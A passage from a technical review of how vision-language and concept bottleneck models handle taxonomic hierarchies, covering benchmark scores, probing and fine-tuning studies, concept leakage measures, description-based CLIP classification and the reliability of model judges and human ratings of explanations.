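| Model | Animals, six levels | Plants, six levels | CUB birds, four levels | ImageNet artefacts, up to seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 63.79 / 42.95 | 62.95 / 35.53 | 87.25 / 81.96 | 86.05 / 27.57 |
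| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 54.20 / 35.73 | 55.00 / 32.82 | 75.04 / 66.36 | 85.61 / 21.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 41.33 / 19.43 | 41.61 / 17.67 | 65.50 / 43.76 | 85.20 / 16.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) | 51.74 / 32.44 | 42.59 / 19.22 | 67.57 / 57.27 | 84.00 / 25.10 |
| BioCLIP2 (2025) | 95.94 / 41.84 | 95.26 / 37.91 | 92.94 / 55.80 | 55.47 / 1.38 |

GPT-4o and BioCLIP2 have nearly equal HCA scores on animals, but BioCLIP2 was far better at naming species and somewhat worse at everything more general. When GPT-4o had an animal's species right, it had the whole path right about two thirds of the time, compared with 44% for BioCLIP2. Leaving out the species questions, GPT-4o was right about 88% of the time and BioCLIP2 about 84%.

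GPT-4o's errors at the six levels are somewhat correlated. If they were independent, its accuracies at those levels would give an HCA of at most 34% on animals, but it achieved 43%.

### Right species, wrong family

A model's answers are inconsistent if it picks the right species but the wrong family, because each species belongs to only one family. The inconsistency also shows that the model did not identify the species by narrowing down from the family it named. HIL-CBM's two classifiers give inconsistent answers in much the same way.

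This inconsistency matters less if someone only needs correct labels, because using a reference tree to look up the ancestors of each species BioCLIP2 predicts would raise its HCA on animals from 42% to 96%. The lookup would not explain why the model predicted a particular species.

A model may also recognise an animal but name the wrong family because it doesn't know the taxonomic term. Many people recognise a clownfish without knowing that it belongs to the family Pomacentridae.

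### Where open models lose the hierarchy

Tan's group argues that the fault in open vision-language models lies in the language model. In these models, a visual encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a projector converts them into input for the language model, and the language model produces the answer. Because the weights are public, researchers can examine each part separately.

The group first tested the visual features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal embeddings. They trained one for each level of the hierarchy at three points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B: after the encoder, after the projector, and at the last layer of the language model. On plants and CUB birds, the probes had higher leaf accuracy and much higher HCA than the model's own answers, and did about equally well at all three points. So the information about species and family reaches the last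 layer, but the model uses it poorly when answering.

However, the comparison favours the probes. They learned from labelled examples of the classes in the test (ten photographs per plant species), while the model had no such training. The group also reported each probe's best test score during training, which slightly inflates the results.

Next, they removed the pictures and gave the models the name of the leaf instead. For example, a model might have to choose which order a blue jay belongs to, with the same four options as before. The language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 64% of the plant paths and 52% of the animal paths completely right. Across the hierarchies, these text scores correlated at 0.86 with HCA divided by leaf accuracy, and the correlations for the other open models of similar size were 0.88 to 0.91.

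The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4o's correlation is 0.80, yet it answered 97% of the animal and plant paths correctly from names alone, and Tan and colleagues accept that language is probably not what limits it. A vague or deep hierarchy is likely to lower both scores, whatever limits the model.

Their fine-tuning experiments also fit the diagnosis less well than the paper suggests. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plant questions with pictures raised its text score by 21 points and its HCA on pictures by 12. The group takes the larger text gain as a sign that language is the bottleneck. But when they trained it on text alone, the text score rose from 64% to 88%, while HCA on plant pictures rose only from 17.7% to 21.8%. If missing knowledge about plant families had been the main obstacle, filling most of the gap should have helped more. (HCA could have reached 42%, the model's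 leaf accuracy after this training.)

GPT-4o's results support the same conclusion. If it had identified each animal's species and then used its information about that species to answer the other questions, its HCA would have been about 62% (0.64 × 0.97), but it was 43%. Apparently, it could match most species to their families but did not use that information when answering questions about pictures.

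There is better evidence that these models fail to use a hierarchy than that they lack one. Even within the language model, probes could recover the higher levels almost perfectly from a plant's name. This may be easier than it sounds, because the first word of a scientific name is the genus, and every genus in the test also appeared in the probes' training data.

Tan's group also tested Gemma-2B, the model in which Park and colleagues found that differences between concepts lie at right angles to their parent concepts. Given only names, it got 1.1% of ImageNet's animal paths right. A version trained to follow instructions got 16.7% right, so the question format probably caused some of the errors. Even so, the geometry did not guarantee consistent answers.

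### Latin names and vague categories

Many of the questions test technical vocabulary as much as vision. A model may correctly identify an albatross without having learned that albatrosses are Procellariiformes. The group also tried questions without rank names such as "order", and scores were slightly lower. That test doesn't rule out a vocabulary problem, because the answer options were still Latin names.

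ImageNet's animals are a better check because their labels use more ordinary words and span up to 11 levels. GPT-4o identified 85.5% of the leaves and 67.7% of the paths, so 79% of the correct leaves also had a correct path. The equivalent figure for iNaturalist's animals was 67%, although many of ImageNet's paths were longer. Vocabulary may therefore account for some of the inconsistency, but probably not all of it.

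The questions about artefacts, the category closest to guitars and kotos, are the least reliable. In WordNet, "instrument" and "musical instrument" were siblings under "device", although a musical instrument is a kind of instrument. Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to help correct such cases, but others remained. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, left out all the ImageNet questions for this reason. They cite a question about a picture of a desktop computer whose options included "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment", with only "machine" counted as correct. Even when GPT-4o was given the artefact's name, it got only 42% of the paths right, so its 28% on pictures is weak evidence about its vision.

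The difficulty of the options matters too. SigLIP identified only 12.7% of the animal species, half the rate expected from guessing, because the wrong options were the incorrect labels it scored highest. When Tan's group drew the wrong options at random, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's leaf accuracy on plants rose from 42% to 94% and its HCA from 18% to 70%. It still got the path wrong for a quarter of the species it identified, down from more than half.

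### Teaching a model to stay on the path

Li's group published a method for making Qwen2.5-VL-7B more consistent across levels in January 2026. They first tried training it to list every level, from kingdom to species, before answering. HCA on plants rose from 18% to 57.5%. On animals it fell from 20% to 4%, because the model had trained only on plants and had learned to begin every list with "Plantae".

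Their final method, VL-Taxon, has two stages:

1. The model works through the levels from general to specific and names the species, without any options to choose from.
2. For each four-choice question, it receives its own species answer and works through the levels again before choosing.

It first learned from worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. All the training pictures were of plants.

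| Test | Original HCA | VL-Taxon | Without written reasoning | Without the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 19.43 | 43.73 | 41.02 | 34.63 |
| Plants | 17.67 | 63.04 | 58.12 | 49.56 |
| CUB birds | 43.76 | 60.67 | 55.32 | 54.56 |

On animals, the share of correctly identified species with a correct path rose from 48% to 72%. This is the most impressive result, since most of the plant species in the test had also appeared in training.

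The last two columns of the table weaken the case for starting recognition with the genus. Removing the reasoning from general to specific lowered HCA by 3 to 5 points, while removing the first stage, and with it the species, lowered it by 6 to 13. The model became consistent mostly by choosing a species and working out the other levels from it.

Tan and colleagues had already prompted the same model to infer the species first, and HCA on animals fell slightly, to 15%. But they also instructed it to respond with only a letter, so it could not write down the species before answering.

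A second repair changes the embeddings. He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, published in March, use BioCLIP2 as a teacher. Their method, TARA, pulls the model's internal picture embeddings towards BioCLIP2's embeddings of the same picture. It also pulls the embedding of the first word of the answer towards BioCLIP2's embedding of the correct label, which may be "bird" or a particular species depending on the question. The loss is

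L = −½ (picture similarity + label similarity)

where both similarities are cosines. The training alternates with reinforcement learning, and BioCLIP2 is no longer needed afterwards.

| Model and test | Original HCA | With reinforcement learning | With TARA as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, plants | 6.46 | 9.23 | 12.78 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, animals | 7.18 | 8.57 | 10.26 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, plants | 10.89 | 17.91 | 19.53 |
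| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, animals | 16.70 | 21.99 | 24.02 |

TARA itself adds a modest 1.6 to 3.6 points. The models are small and were trained on only one picture per species. The paper also reports better recognition of insects from rare or undescribed species, with a combined score for precision and recall that rose from 23 to 33 for the order but only from 11.5 to 12.7 for the family. These figures may be unreliable, because the scores without TARA are identical for known and new species, which is unlikely if they come from different pictures.

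In July the same three researchers published a method closer to genus and differentia, in *Learning Taxonomic Trees with Hierarchical Representation Regularization for Large Multimodal Models* (2026). One part of its loss uses cones in hyperbolic space, like those in Uyterlinde's model, and penalises a specific concept for lying outside the cone of its parent:

L = max(0, angle from the parent − half-angle of the cone)

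A flower 40 degrees from "plant" incurs a penalty of 10 degrees if the cone's half-angle is 30 degrees, and none if the half-angle is 45. This penalty alone would let all the flowers bunch together inside the cone, so a second part pushes similar siblings apart. The paper reports consistent improvements for several families of open models. The second part separates siblings without identifying a distinguishing feature that a user could check.

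### Credit for a less specific answer

Giving a model four options makes a question much easier than it would be in ordinary use. Without options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named 3.9% of the plant species correctly and got 0.1% of the paths right. But free answers are hard to mark. If the label is "Norway spruce" and the model answers "I see a conifer", a test that looks for the exact label counts it as wrong.

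Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, give partial credit with precision and recall, which Nguyen's group also used to score HCEP's paths. Precision falls when the answer's path contains something false, and recall when it leaves out part of the correct path. A combined score, F1, is their harmonic mean. Suppose a photograph shows an acoustic guitar, and the correct path is musical instrument, stringed instrument, guitar, acoustic guitar:

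| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Stringed instrument | 2/2 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Electric guitar | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Koto | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.57 |

The F1 score ranks "electric guitar", which is false, above "stringed instrument", which is true. Precision is a better measure for a user who prefers a cautious answer to a wrong one. But it isn't enough on its own, since a model that always answered "musical instrument" would have perfect precision on a collection of instruments.

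Snæbjarnarson's group compared eight models on 6,000 iNaturalist pictures. GPT-4 had the most exact matches, but a chat version of the open model Qwen-VL had the highest precision and F1. GPT-4 gave more specific answers, and more of the detail was wrong. LLaVA, another open model, had the fewest exact matches but high precision, because it tended to give general, correct answers.

The rankings depend on a program that places each free answer in the tree. On 416 answers that the researchers placed by hand, the best version chose the exact node 47% of the time, though its mistakes were usually close. The method also scores only one answer per picture, so it can't show whether a model would contradict itself at another level.

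### The models of 2026

GPT-4o, from 2024, is the newest proprietary model with an HCA score in any of these studies. Li's group still used it as the proprietary reference in January 2026. The scores are therefore a poor basis for judging the strongest models at the end of 2026.

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more recent test of 18 open models on 100,000 pictures of organisms. The models answered freely at each rank. On average, they were right 72.5% of the time for the phylum, 54.5% for the class, 38.2% for the family, 24.7% for the genus and 12.3% for the full scientific name. The phylum score is less impressive than it looks, because half the pictures showed chordates and a program that always answered "Chordata" would score 50%.

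The study doesn't report HCA, but the average can't be above 12.3%. Nine of the models identified the order more accurately than the class above it, which suggests that they sometimes got the specific answer right and the general one wrong. Terminology may explain part of this. The reference database treats Squamata (lizards and snakes) as a class, so a model that gave the traditional answer, "Reptilia", would probably be marked wrong.

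With four options, the same models chose the right common name 64.5% of the time, but without options they produced it 3.9% of the time. Increasing model size improved accuracy mainly at the general ranks. Going from 8 to 38 billion parameters raised InternVL3's accuracy by 18.7 points for the class and 6.5 for the scientific name.

In this test, BioCLIP2 did better on general ranks than on specific ones, scoring 87% for the class and 54% for the scientific name. *RealBirdID* (2026) found the same pattern for birds. BioCLIP2 picked the right genus out of 248 for 76% of the pictures, but the right species out of 3,561 for only 41%. In Tan's four-choice test, however, it did best at the species level. Its weakness at general levels there may be partly due to the format, which narrows thousands of species to four options but rules out few of the handful of phyla.

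*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) runs a related test on newer proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, using questions at different levels of detail about CUB and iNaturalist pictures. But HCA can't be calculated from separate accuracies for each level, as the example with 90% at six levels shows.

More accurate models may not have more human-like hierarchies. Among the 13 CLIP-type models that Schwalbe and colleagues studied, those with higher zero-shot accuracy had embeddings that agreed less with human-built hierarchies. But a model that can write before it answers can be consistent even if its embeddings don't match the human hierarchy. It can name the species, then its family and order, and check its answer against them. GPT-4o already had nearly all the knowledge of animals and plants this requires.

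## Do the features a model names mean what they say, and do they decide its answer?

A vision-language model can write "stringed instrument, six strings, so a guitar" and be right at every step without having used the number of strings to identify the guitar. The explanation is faithful only if what the model calls "six strings" tracks whether the instrument has six strings, and if the model's answer depends on that feature.

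Whether a feature matches its name and whether it affects the model's answer are separate questions. A network might count strings accurately but give the count almost no weight in its final decision. Another might rely heavily on a score labelled "six strings" that actually responds to stage lighting. To check whether the score tracks the strings, a researcher changes other things in the picture and sees whether the score stays the same. To check whether the answer depends on the feature, the researcher changes the strings, or the score itself, and sees whether the answer changes.

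Concept bottleneck models predict the class only from scores for named features, so their answers are guaranteed to depend on those scores. Their main weakness is that a score may not measure the feature it is named after. When a model explains its answer in ordinary prose, the weaker point is usually whether the answer depends on the features it mentions.

### How a score picks up extra information

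The best-known failure of tracking is concept leakage, in which a concept's score contains information that helps predict the class but is not part of the concept's meaning. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it with an artificial task that has two concepts, each present or absent. The correct answer is "yes" if at least one is present.

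Three bottleneck models learned this task. One learned the concepts separately from the answer and passed on only a 0 or a 1 for each. Its scores for the first concept were close to the true values, apart from some uncertain cases near 0.5. The other two learned the concepts and the answer together and passed on probabilities. When training gave the concepts a moderate weight, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the answer. When training gave the concepts very little weight, the scores resembled the answer more than the concept they were named after.

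A made-up set of scores for the first concept shows why this is hard to notice:

| First concept | Second concept | Correct answer | Clean score | Leaky score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| present | absent | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| present | present | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, both scores always classify the first concept correctly, so they have the same concept accuracy. But the leaky score is also enough to determine the answer, which is "yes" whenever the score is above 0.1. A user who reads 0.4 as "probably absent" is right about the concept but misunderstands how the model uses the number.

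### Measuring leakage

Parisini's group proposes two measures. Both use entropy, H, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, and mutual information, I, which is how much of that uncertainty disappears when one learns something else. Concepts-task leakage compares what the learned score reveals about the answer with what the true concept would reveal:

CTL = max(0, I(score, answer)/H(answer) − I(true concept, answer)/H(answer))

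If the two concepts in the example are independent and each is present half the time, knowing the first removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the leaky score removes all of it, so its leakage is the difference, 0.62, compared with 0 for the clean score.

Interconcept leakage measures how much more two learned scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do:

ICL = max(0, I(score 1, score 2)/√(H(score 1) × H(score 2)) − the same ratio for the true concepts)

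In the example, knowing one true concept doesn't help predict the other. But whenever the first concept is absent, the second can be determined from the leaky score, which gives a leakage of 0.41 if the second concept's own score is clean.

The group checked both measures against a more direct test, in which they replaced all of a model's scores with the true concepts, much as Koh's group did to simulate corrections. Two models trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes got nearly every concept and class right. Given the true concepts, one kept its accuracy, but the other fell to 67 percentage points below what a classifier trained on true concepts could achieve, because it had relied on extra information encoded in its scores. Across eight datasets, concepts-task leakage correlated with this loss at 0.49 to 0.84, including 0.72 on the bird dataset CUB.

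On CUB, however, the measures can miss a network that infers the attributes from the species. A classifier given the true attributes identified every bird's species, which suggests that all birds of a species had the same attributes, as in Koh's version of the dataset. The network's scores would then contain no more information about the species than the true attributes do, so its measured leakage would be zero.

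Leakage has several causes, some of them hard to avoid. One is an incomplete list of concepts. When Parisini's group removed concepts, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons. Suppose a bottleneck model has a score for "six strings" but none for "played with a bow". It can't tell a guitar from a six-string viola da gamba, so training favors encoding information about the bow in the "six strings" score. Another cause is a final classifier that is too simple for the task. Designers often choose a single layer of weights because people can read it. But when the right answer was not a simple weighted sum of the concepts, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

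Concept embedding models, which Hill's group extended in HiCEM, leak information under any choice of settings. Training checks only the probability of each concept, so the concept's embedding can carry other information. Parisini and colleagues point to an earlier experiment on CUB in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged.

Corrections are not a reliable test of these models either. On CUB, the embedding that a correction selects carried more information about the species than the embedding it replaced, so accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the concept's meaning. The group did not test HiCEM, but its good response to corrections may have the same explanation.

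### Turning the user's knobs

Leakage is a departure from what a concept is supposed to mean. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue that the user decides that meaning. They point out that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that the patient would not understand. Passerini also belongs to the Trento group behind the genus-and-differentia proposal.

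They describe interpretability as a game of transferring names. Imagine a panel with one knob for each of the user's own concepts, such as the number of strings, the colour of the body and the lighting. The user turns a knob and watches the model's scores. If the user can work out which score goes with which knob, the score can take the knob's name. The model's representation is "aligned" with the user's when every score that is meant to be interpretable has the form

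M_j = μ_j(G_π(j), N_j)

Here M_j is the score, G_π(j) is the one human concept matched to it, and N_j is random noise. The definition has two requirements:

1. As long as the matched concept stays fixed, the score does not change, whatever happens to the other concepts.
2. On average, turning the knob in one direction always moves the score in one direction.

The leaky score in the table fails the first requirement because, when the first concept is absent, changing the second moves the score from 0.1 to 0.4. Marconato's group proves that an aligned representation has no leakage, at least when the user's concepts can vary independently.

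Researchers had often linked interpretability to a weaker property called disentanglement, in which each score carries information about at most one underlying factor. The group shows that disentanglement is equivalent to the first requirement alone. Suppose a score depends only on an instrument's number of strings, and is 2 for four strings, 9 for six and 5 for thirteen. The score is disentangled, but nobody could guess its value for a twelve-string guitar. The second requirement rules out such a score.

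It also rules out "six strings" as a score for the number of strings, because that score should rise at six and fall again at seven. To avoid this, the user's concept can be whether there are six strings, or several scores can share one concept. Marconato and colleagues allow scores to share a concept through "block-wise" alignment, in which separate scores for four, six and thirteen strings would all belong to the number of strings. The user must still be able to anticipate how the scores change together, and Marconato and colleagues concede that only user studies can establish this.

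A concept hierarchy complicates the game further because its concepts are not independent. For example, an instrument can't have six strings without having strings. The group's most general version covers concepts that affect one another, such as the temperature of a metal object and the colour that depends on it. The model's scores should then change together in the same way. By analogy, taking the strings off a guitar should lower the scores for both "taut strings" and "six strings", although these concepts are linked logically rather than causally.

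The definition is clear about what tracking would require, but it is hard to apply to photographs because nobody can change the number of strings in a real picture while leaving the rest unchanged. Computer-generated pictures make this easy, and most of the experiments use them. Alignment also doesn't show that the model's answer depends on a feature, because a perfectly aligned score can have a weight of zero in the final decision.

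### GlanceNets

The same three researchers had already built a network around an earlier version of the definition. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, describe a bottleneck model that works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the picture into two sets of numbers. One set should match human concepts, and the other has no names.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the picture from both sets, so details that fit none of the named concepts have somewhere else to go.
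3. A classifier predicts the class from the named concepts only.
4. The network rejects a picture as unfamiliar if its numbers lie too far from the typical point of every class, or if the rebuilt picture differs too much from the original.

The GlanceNets paper measured alignment by checking how well a simple linear formula could recover each human concept from only a few of the network's scores. GlanceNets were better aligned than ordinary bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons, and their accuracy was similar in 14 of the 15.

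Their leakage test used handwritten digits. The networks learned the concepts "4" and "5" from pictures of those two digits alone. The researchers then tried to sort all the other digits into odd and even using only the two concept scores. This should be impossible, since a 3 is neither a 4 nor a 5. But an ordinary bottleneck model's scores gave the right answer about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper doubles this difference and reports 28% leakage, compared with about 2% for GlanceNets.

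The network achieved this result by rejecting about 85% of the test digits. Without the rejection step, its leakage was around 30%, so its concepts were no cleaner than the ordinary model's. The experiment treated each rejection as a random guess, so a network that rejected every picture would have scored a perfect 0%.

Rejecting unfamiliar images is still useful, because a score for strings that a network learned from guitars may mean very little in a picture of a loom. The Extreme Value Machine in the Trento group's smart glasses has a similar option. But rejection only limits where people can use a score and doesn't make the score a better measure of the named feature.

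### Descriptions and random words

Other researchers skipped the training and put the features directly into words. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which visible features would help to recognise each class, and then used CLIP to look for them. The score of a class is the average over its n features:

score(class) = (1/n) × Σ similarity(picture, "class, which has feature")

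For a hen, the features include a beak and feathers. Menon and Vondrick called the method explainable by construction, because a user can see which features scored high. The method also seemed to improve recognition, with accuracy on ImageNet rising from 58.5% to 63.0% for the smallest version of CLIP.

The method's weakness is that a feature's score may not reflect whether the image shows that feature, because every text also contains the name of the class. A photograph of a guitar will match "guitar, which has six strings" quite well because of the word "guitar", even if the strings are out of view. Menon and Vondrick had a good reason for including the name, since a "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant.

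Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, tested this by replacing the features with nonsense, such as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". The table shows accuracy in per cent for the same version of CLIP:

| Text used for each class | Average of eight datasets | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34 | 51.28 |
| Name and GPT-3's features | 58.56 | 52.47 |
| Name and random words or characters | 58.57 | 52.38 |
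| Name and GPT-3's features for another class | 55.03 | 52.52 |
| Broad category and name | 58.96 | 52.23 |

Random text did as well as GPT-3's features. The benefit seems to come mostly from averaging over many slightly different texts, which gives a steadier estimate of where the class lies in CLIP's embedding space. When Roth's group used only the best-matching feature instead of the average, accuracy over 11 datasets fell slightly below that of the class name alone. Once both methods used CLIP's usual opening, "A photo of a", the features improved accuracy on ImageNet by only 1.1 points instead of 4.5.

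The features have some effect on the answer. Giving each class another class's features lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points, and GPT-3's features changed more of CLIP's answers than random text did. But swapping the features made no difference on CUB, where they should matter most, because its 200 classes share the genus "bird" (the broader category in a definition) and only their distinguishing features separate them.

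Naming the genus, or broad category, as in "a photo of a food: a waffle", raised average accuracy more than GPT-3's features did, even though three of the eight datasets had no usable broad category. This is partly because the category clarifies ambiguous names, such as "boxer" for a dog. The category's meaning clearly mattered for pictures of food, where "food" gave 84.7% and "bird" 79.9%, but on the bird pictures, "food" and "land use" did slightly better than "bird".

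The strongest evidence for the descriptions comes from things that were not in CLIP's training data. Menon and Vondrick added five pictures of the word game Wordle, which became popular after CLIP was trained, to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. All five were among the ten best matches when CLIP used the descriptions, but none were when it used the name alone. They got a similar result with the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. So CLIP can use a description when the name is no help, but two categories with five pictures each are a small test, and recognisers are mostly used on things whose names they have learned.

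### "Bird pizza"

Researchers have since used random words as a control for bottleneck models too. Wang and Paschke used random phrases, unrelated to the dataset or the hierarchy, as a baseline for their concept tree. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced every concept in an existing model, VLG-CBM, with a phrase such as "bird pizza". The paper shows examples in which the model still identified the bird correctly from just one or two of these phrases.

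The fault comes from how VLG-CBM gets its training labels. Each class has its own list of concepts, and another model looks for those concepts only in pictures of that class. If "bird pizza" is on the list for cardinals, every picture labelled as containing it shows a cardinal. The network then learns to recognise cardinals, and the resulting score is labelled "bird pizza". The answer does depend on that score, but the score doesn't track the named concept at all. A plausible name such as "red crest" would make the same failure look like a good explanation.

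Some of the real lists are not much better than random ones. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists unsuitable concepts that language models supplied for CUB and that passed the designers' own filters, such as "loud, rasping voice", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. The last came from the label-free bottleneck whose concepts HIL-CBM reused, so HIL-CBM may have inherited it. A photograph can't show a voice or a mineral's hardness, so a score with either name must depend on something else.

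Concept filters mostly check wording. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a pipeline that discards concepts that are longer than 30 characters, too similar to a class name or nearly the same as another concept. On CIFAR-100, this cut the average number of concepts per class from 26 to 17. A concept can pass these checks without describing the class. For example, "a Mohs hardness of 10" would pass as a concept for a bird, because it is short, resembles no bird's name and is unlikely to have a near-duplicate.

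One alternative is a general vocabulary not written for the task. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), four networks were 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate with such vocabularies than with lists from language models. The paper attributes the difference to made-up associations in the language models' lists. That may be right, but accuracy is weak evidence for it because random words can also give high accuracy.

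### A guitar in description logic

Another way to make explanations more reliable is to demand a stricter form. Description logic is a formal language for definitions, and it allows a program to check whether a conclusion follows from them. The Trento definition of a guitar would look roughly like this:

Guitar ≡ StringedInstrument ⊓ hasVisualFeature(SixStrings)

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ≡ means that the two sides always go together. The genus comes first and the differentia second. The model also has to state facts about the picture:

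StringedInstrument(picture)
hasVisualFeature(picture, SixStrings)

A reasoning program can then derive Guitar(picture). A weaker axiom, Guitar ⊑ hasVisualFeature(SixStrings), means only that every guitar has six strings, so the program can't use it to infer that something with six strings is a guitar.

This logic cannot express "usually", so a twelve-string guitar contradicts both axioms. The reasoning program can confirm that the conclusion follows from the axiom and the facts, but not that the picture shows six strings or that the model used the axiom to reach its answer.

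Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, tested whether general vision-language models can produce such axioms. Four models each saw one or five labelled examples of each of two, three or four classes, then classified a new picture. The classes came from datasets of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. In separate conditions, the models gave no explanation, a short prose explanation, a list of features, if-then rules, or axioms. The axioms combined visual features without a separate genus. The prompt also defined ⊑ to mean that pictures of a class "tend to have" a feature, which is more sensible than the symbol's actual meaning in description logic.

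The 2,080 runs produced these accuracies, in per cent:

| Explanation | Average | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 |
| Prose | 93.6 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 |
| List of features | 93.1 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 |
| If-then rules | 92.3 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 |
| Axioms | 90.1 | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 |

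Average accuracy falls at every step, but most of the fall comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B. Without it, the average only drops from 93.3% to 92.5%. Llama 4 Scout was slightly more accurate with axioms than with no explanation, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accurate of the four, lost less than a percentage point. The paper concludes that explaining is harder than predicting alone, but the drop looks more like a weakness of some models with an unfamiliar format than a general effect of giving reasons.

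The axioms themselves were poor. A judge model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine scales, including "local discriminativeness", the share of the named features that set the chosen class apart from the other options. This roughly measures whether the explanation contains a differentia. If-then rules scored 3.91, prose 3.69, lists of features 3.62 and axioms 3.10. Qwen's axioms scored only 1.69, although the judge rated them perfectly concise and mostly free of invented details. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the syntax of the logic without including features that separate the classes.

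### Good reasons and right answers

The same scale was the best overall predictor of a correct answer. Explanations that named more discriminative features tended to accompany correct answers in every format, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35 for prose, lists and rules and 0.21 for axioms. The explanation came before the label in every condition, so finding the differentia may have led the models to the correct answer, but the correlation doesn't show that it did.

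Easy questions would produce the same pattern. Using five labelled examples per class instead of one raised accuracy by 7 percentage points and raised the discriminativeness score. Adding more classes lowered both. When a model has to tell a guitar from a flute in a clear photograph, the answer is easy to get and the strings are easy to mention, whether or not the model used them. Differences between models have a similar effect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had both the best answers and the most discriminative explanations.

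A wrong answer can also lower the score directly. If a model mistakes a koto for a guitar, it has to name visible features that support "guitar", and the koto has hardly any. The judge was told to ignore whether the answer was correct, but it saw the picture and the predicted class and rated how well the features supported that class.

To test whether a model's answer depends on a feature, researchers could change only that feature and see whether the answer changes. They could edit a photograph so that the guitar has four strings, or correct the line "six strings" in the model's explanation before it writes the label. The study included neither test. It shows that discriminative explanations and correct answers tend to occur together, which would help a user decide when to trust an answer, but it doesn't show whether the features decided the answer.

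### A model as the judge

The judge was GPT-5 Thinking Mini. To check it, three of the researchers rated 192 of the explanations, with two people rating each one. The judge's ratings for discriminativeness correlated with theirs at 0.66, which is reasonable for this kind of scale. However, the researchers' screen showed correct predictions in green and incorrect ones in red. If both they and the judge gave higher ratings to explanations for correct answers, that alone would have produced some agreement.

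The judge also didn't see the labelled examples that the models had used. To test whether this mattered, the group had a second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, rate the same explanations with and without the examples. Its discriminativeness ratings hardly changed on average, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63. The correlation between the two judges was lower, at about 0.53. A judge model therefore seems good enough to compare formats over thousands of explanations, but not to decide whether a single explanation is sound.

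It did much worse on the scales closest to tracking. Its ratings of whether every stated feature was visible in the picture had a correlation of 0.38 with the researchers' ratings, partly because nearly all explanations scored close to 5. For ratings of whether the explanation counted things correctly, the correlation was 0.23, and the two judge models' ratings had a correlation of only 0.17 with each other. The researchers also found the counting scale hard to apply consistently. A judge model's approval is therefore least reliable for features that state a count, such as "six strings".

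## Do people find that the explanations match their concepts?

People rate two-level explanations somewhat higher than flat ones, and they usually agree with the narrower concepts that HiCEM finds within a broad one. But these ratings measure how plausible people find an explanation. When people had to use explanations to catch or correct a model's mistakes, the benefits were smaller and depended on the task.

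### Ratings of hierarchical explanations

Xie and colleagues asked 50 people to rate explanations from HIL-CBM and the flat label-free model for 35 random ImageNet pictures. They rated how much each explanation helped them understand why the model had chosen the correct class, and how much they agreed that it was accurate, on a scale from 1 ("none at all") to 5 ("a great deal").

| | Flat model | HIL-CBM |
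|---|---|---|
| Average for helpfulness | 2.85 | 3.39 |
| Average for accuracy of the explanation | 2.84 | 3.38 |
| Ratings of 4 or 5 for helpfulness | 33.6% | 50.5% |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 for helpfulness | 41.0% | 22.5% |

The improvement of 0.54 points on each question is moderate, at a little under half the standard deviation of the ratings.

Each model's average rating was almost the same on both questions, which suggests that raters answered both from a general impression. They couldn't look inside the network, so they could only judge "accurate" by whether the features seemed to fit the picture.

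The study also doesn't show that the hierarchy caused the better ratings. HIL-CBM's explanations contain general features as well as specific ones, and raters may have liked having more information. A useful control would have been to look up the general category in a reference tree and add it to the start of the flat model's explanation, as in "this is a dog".

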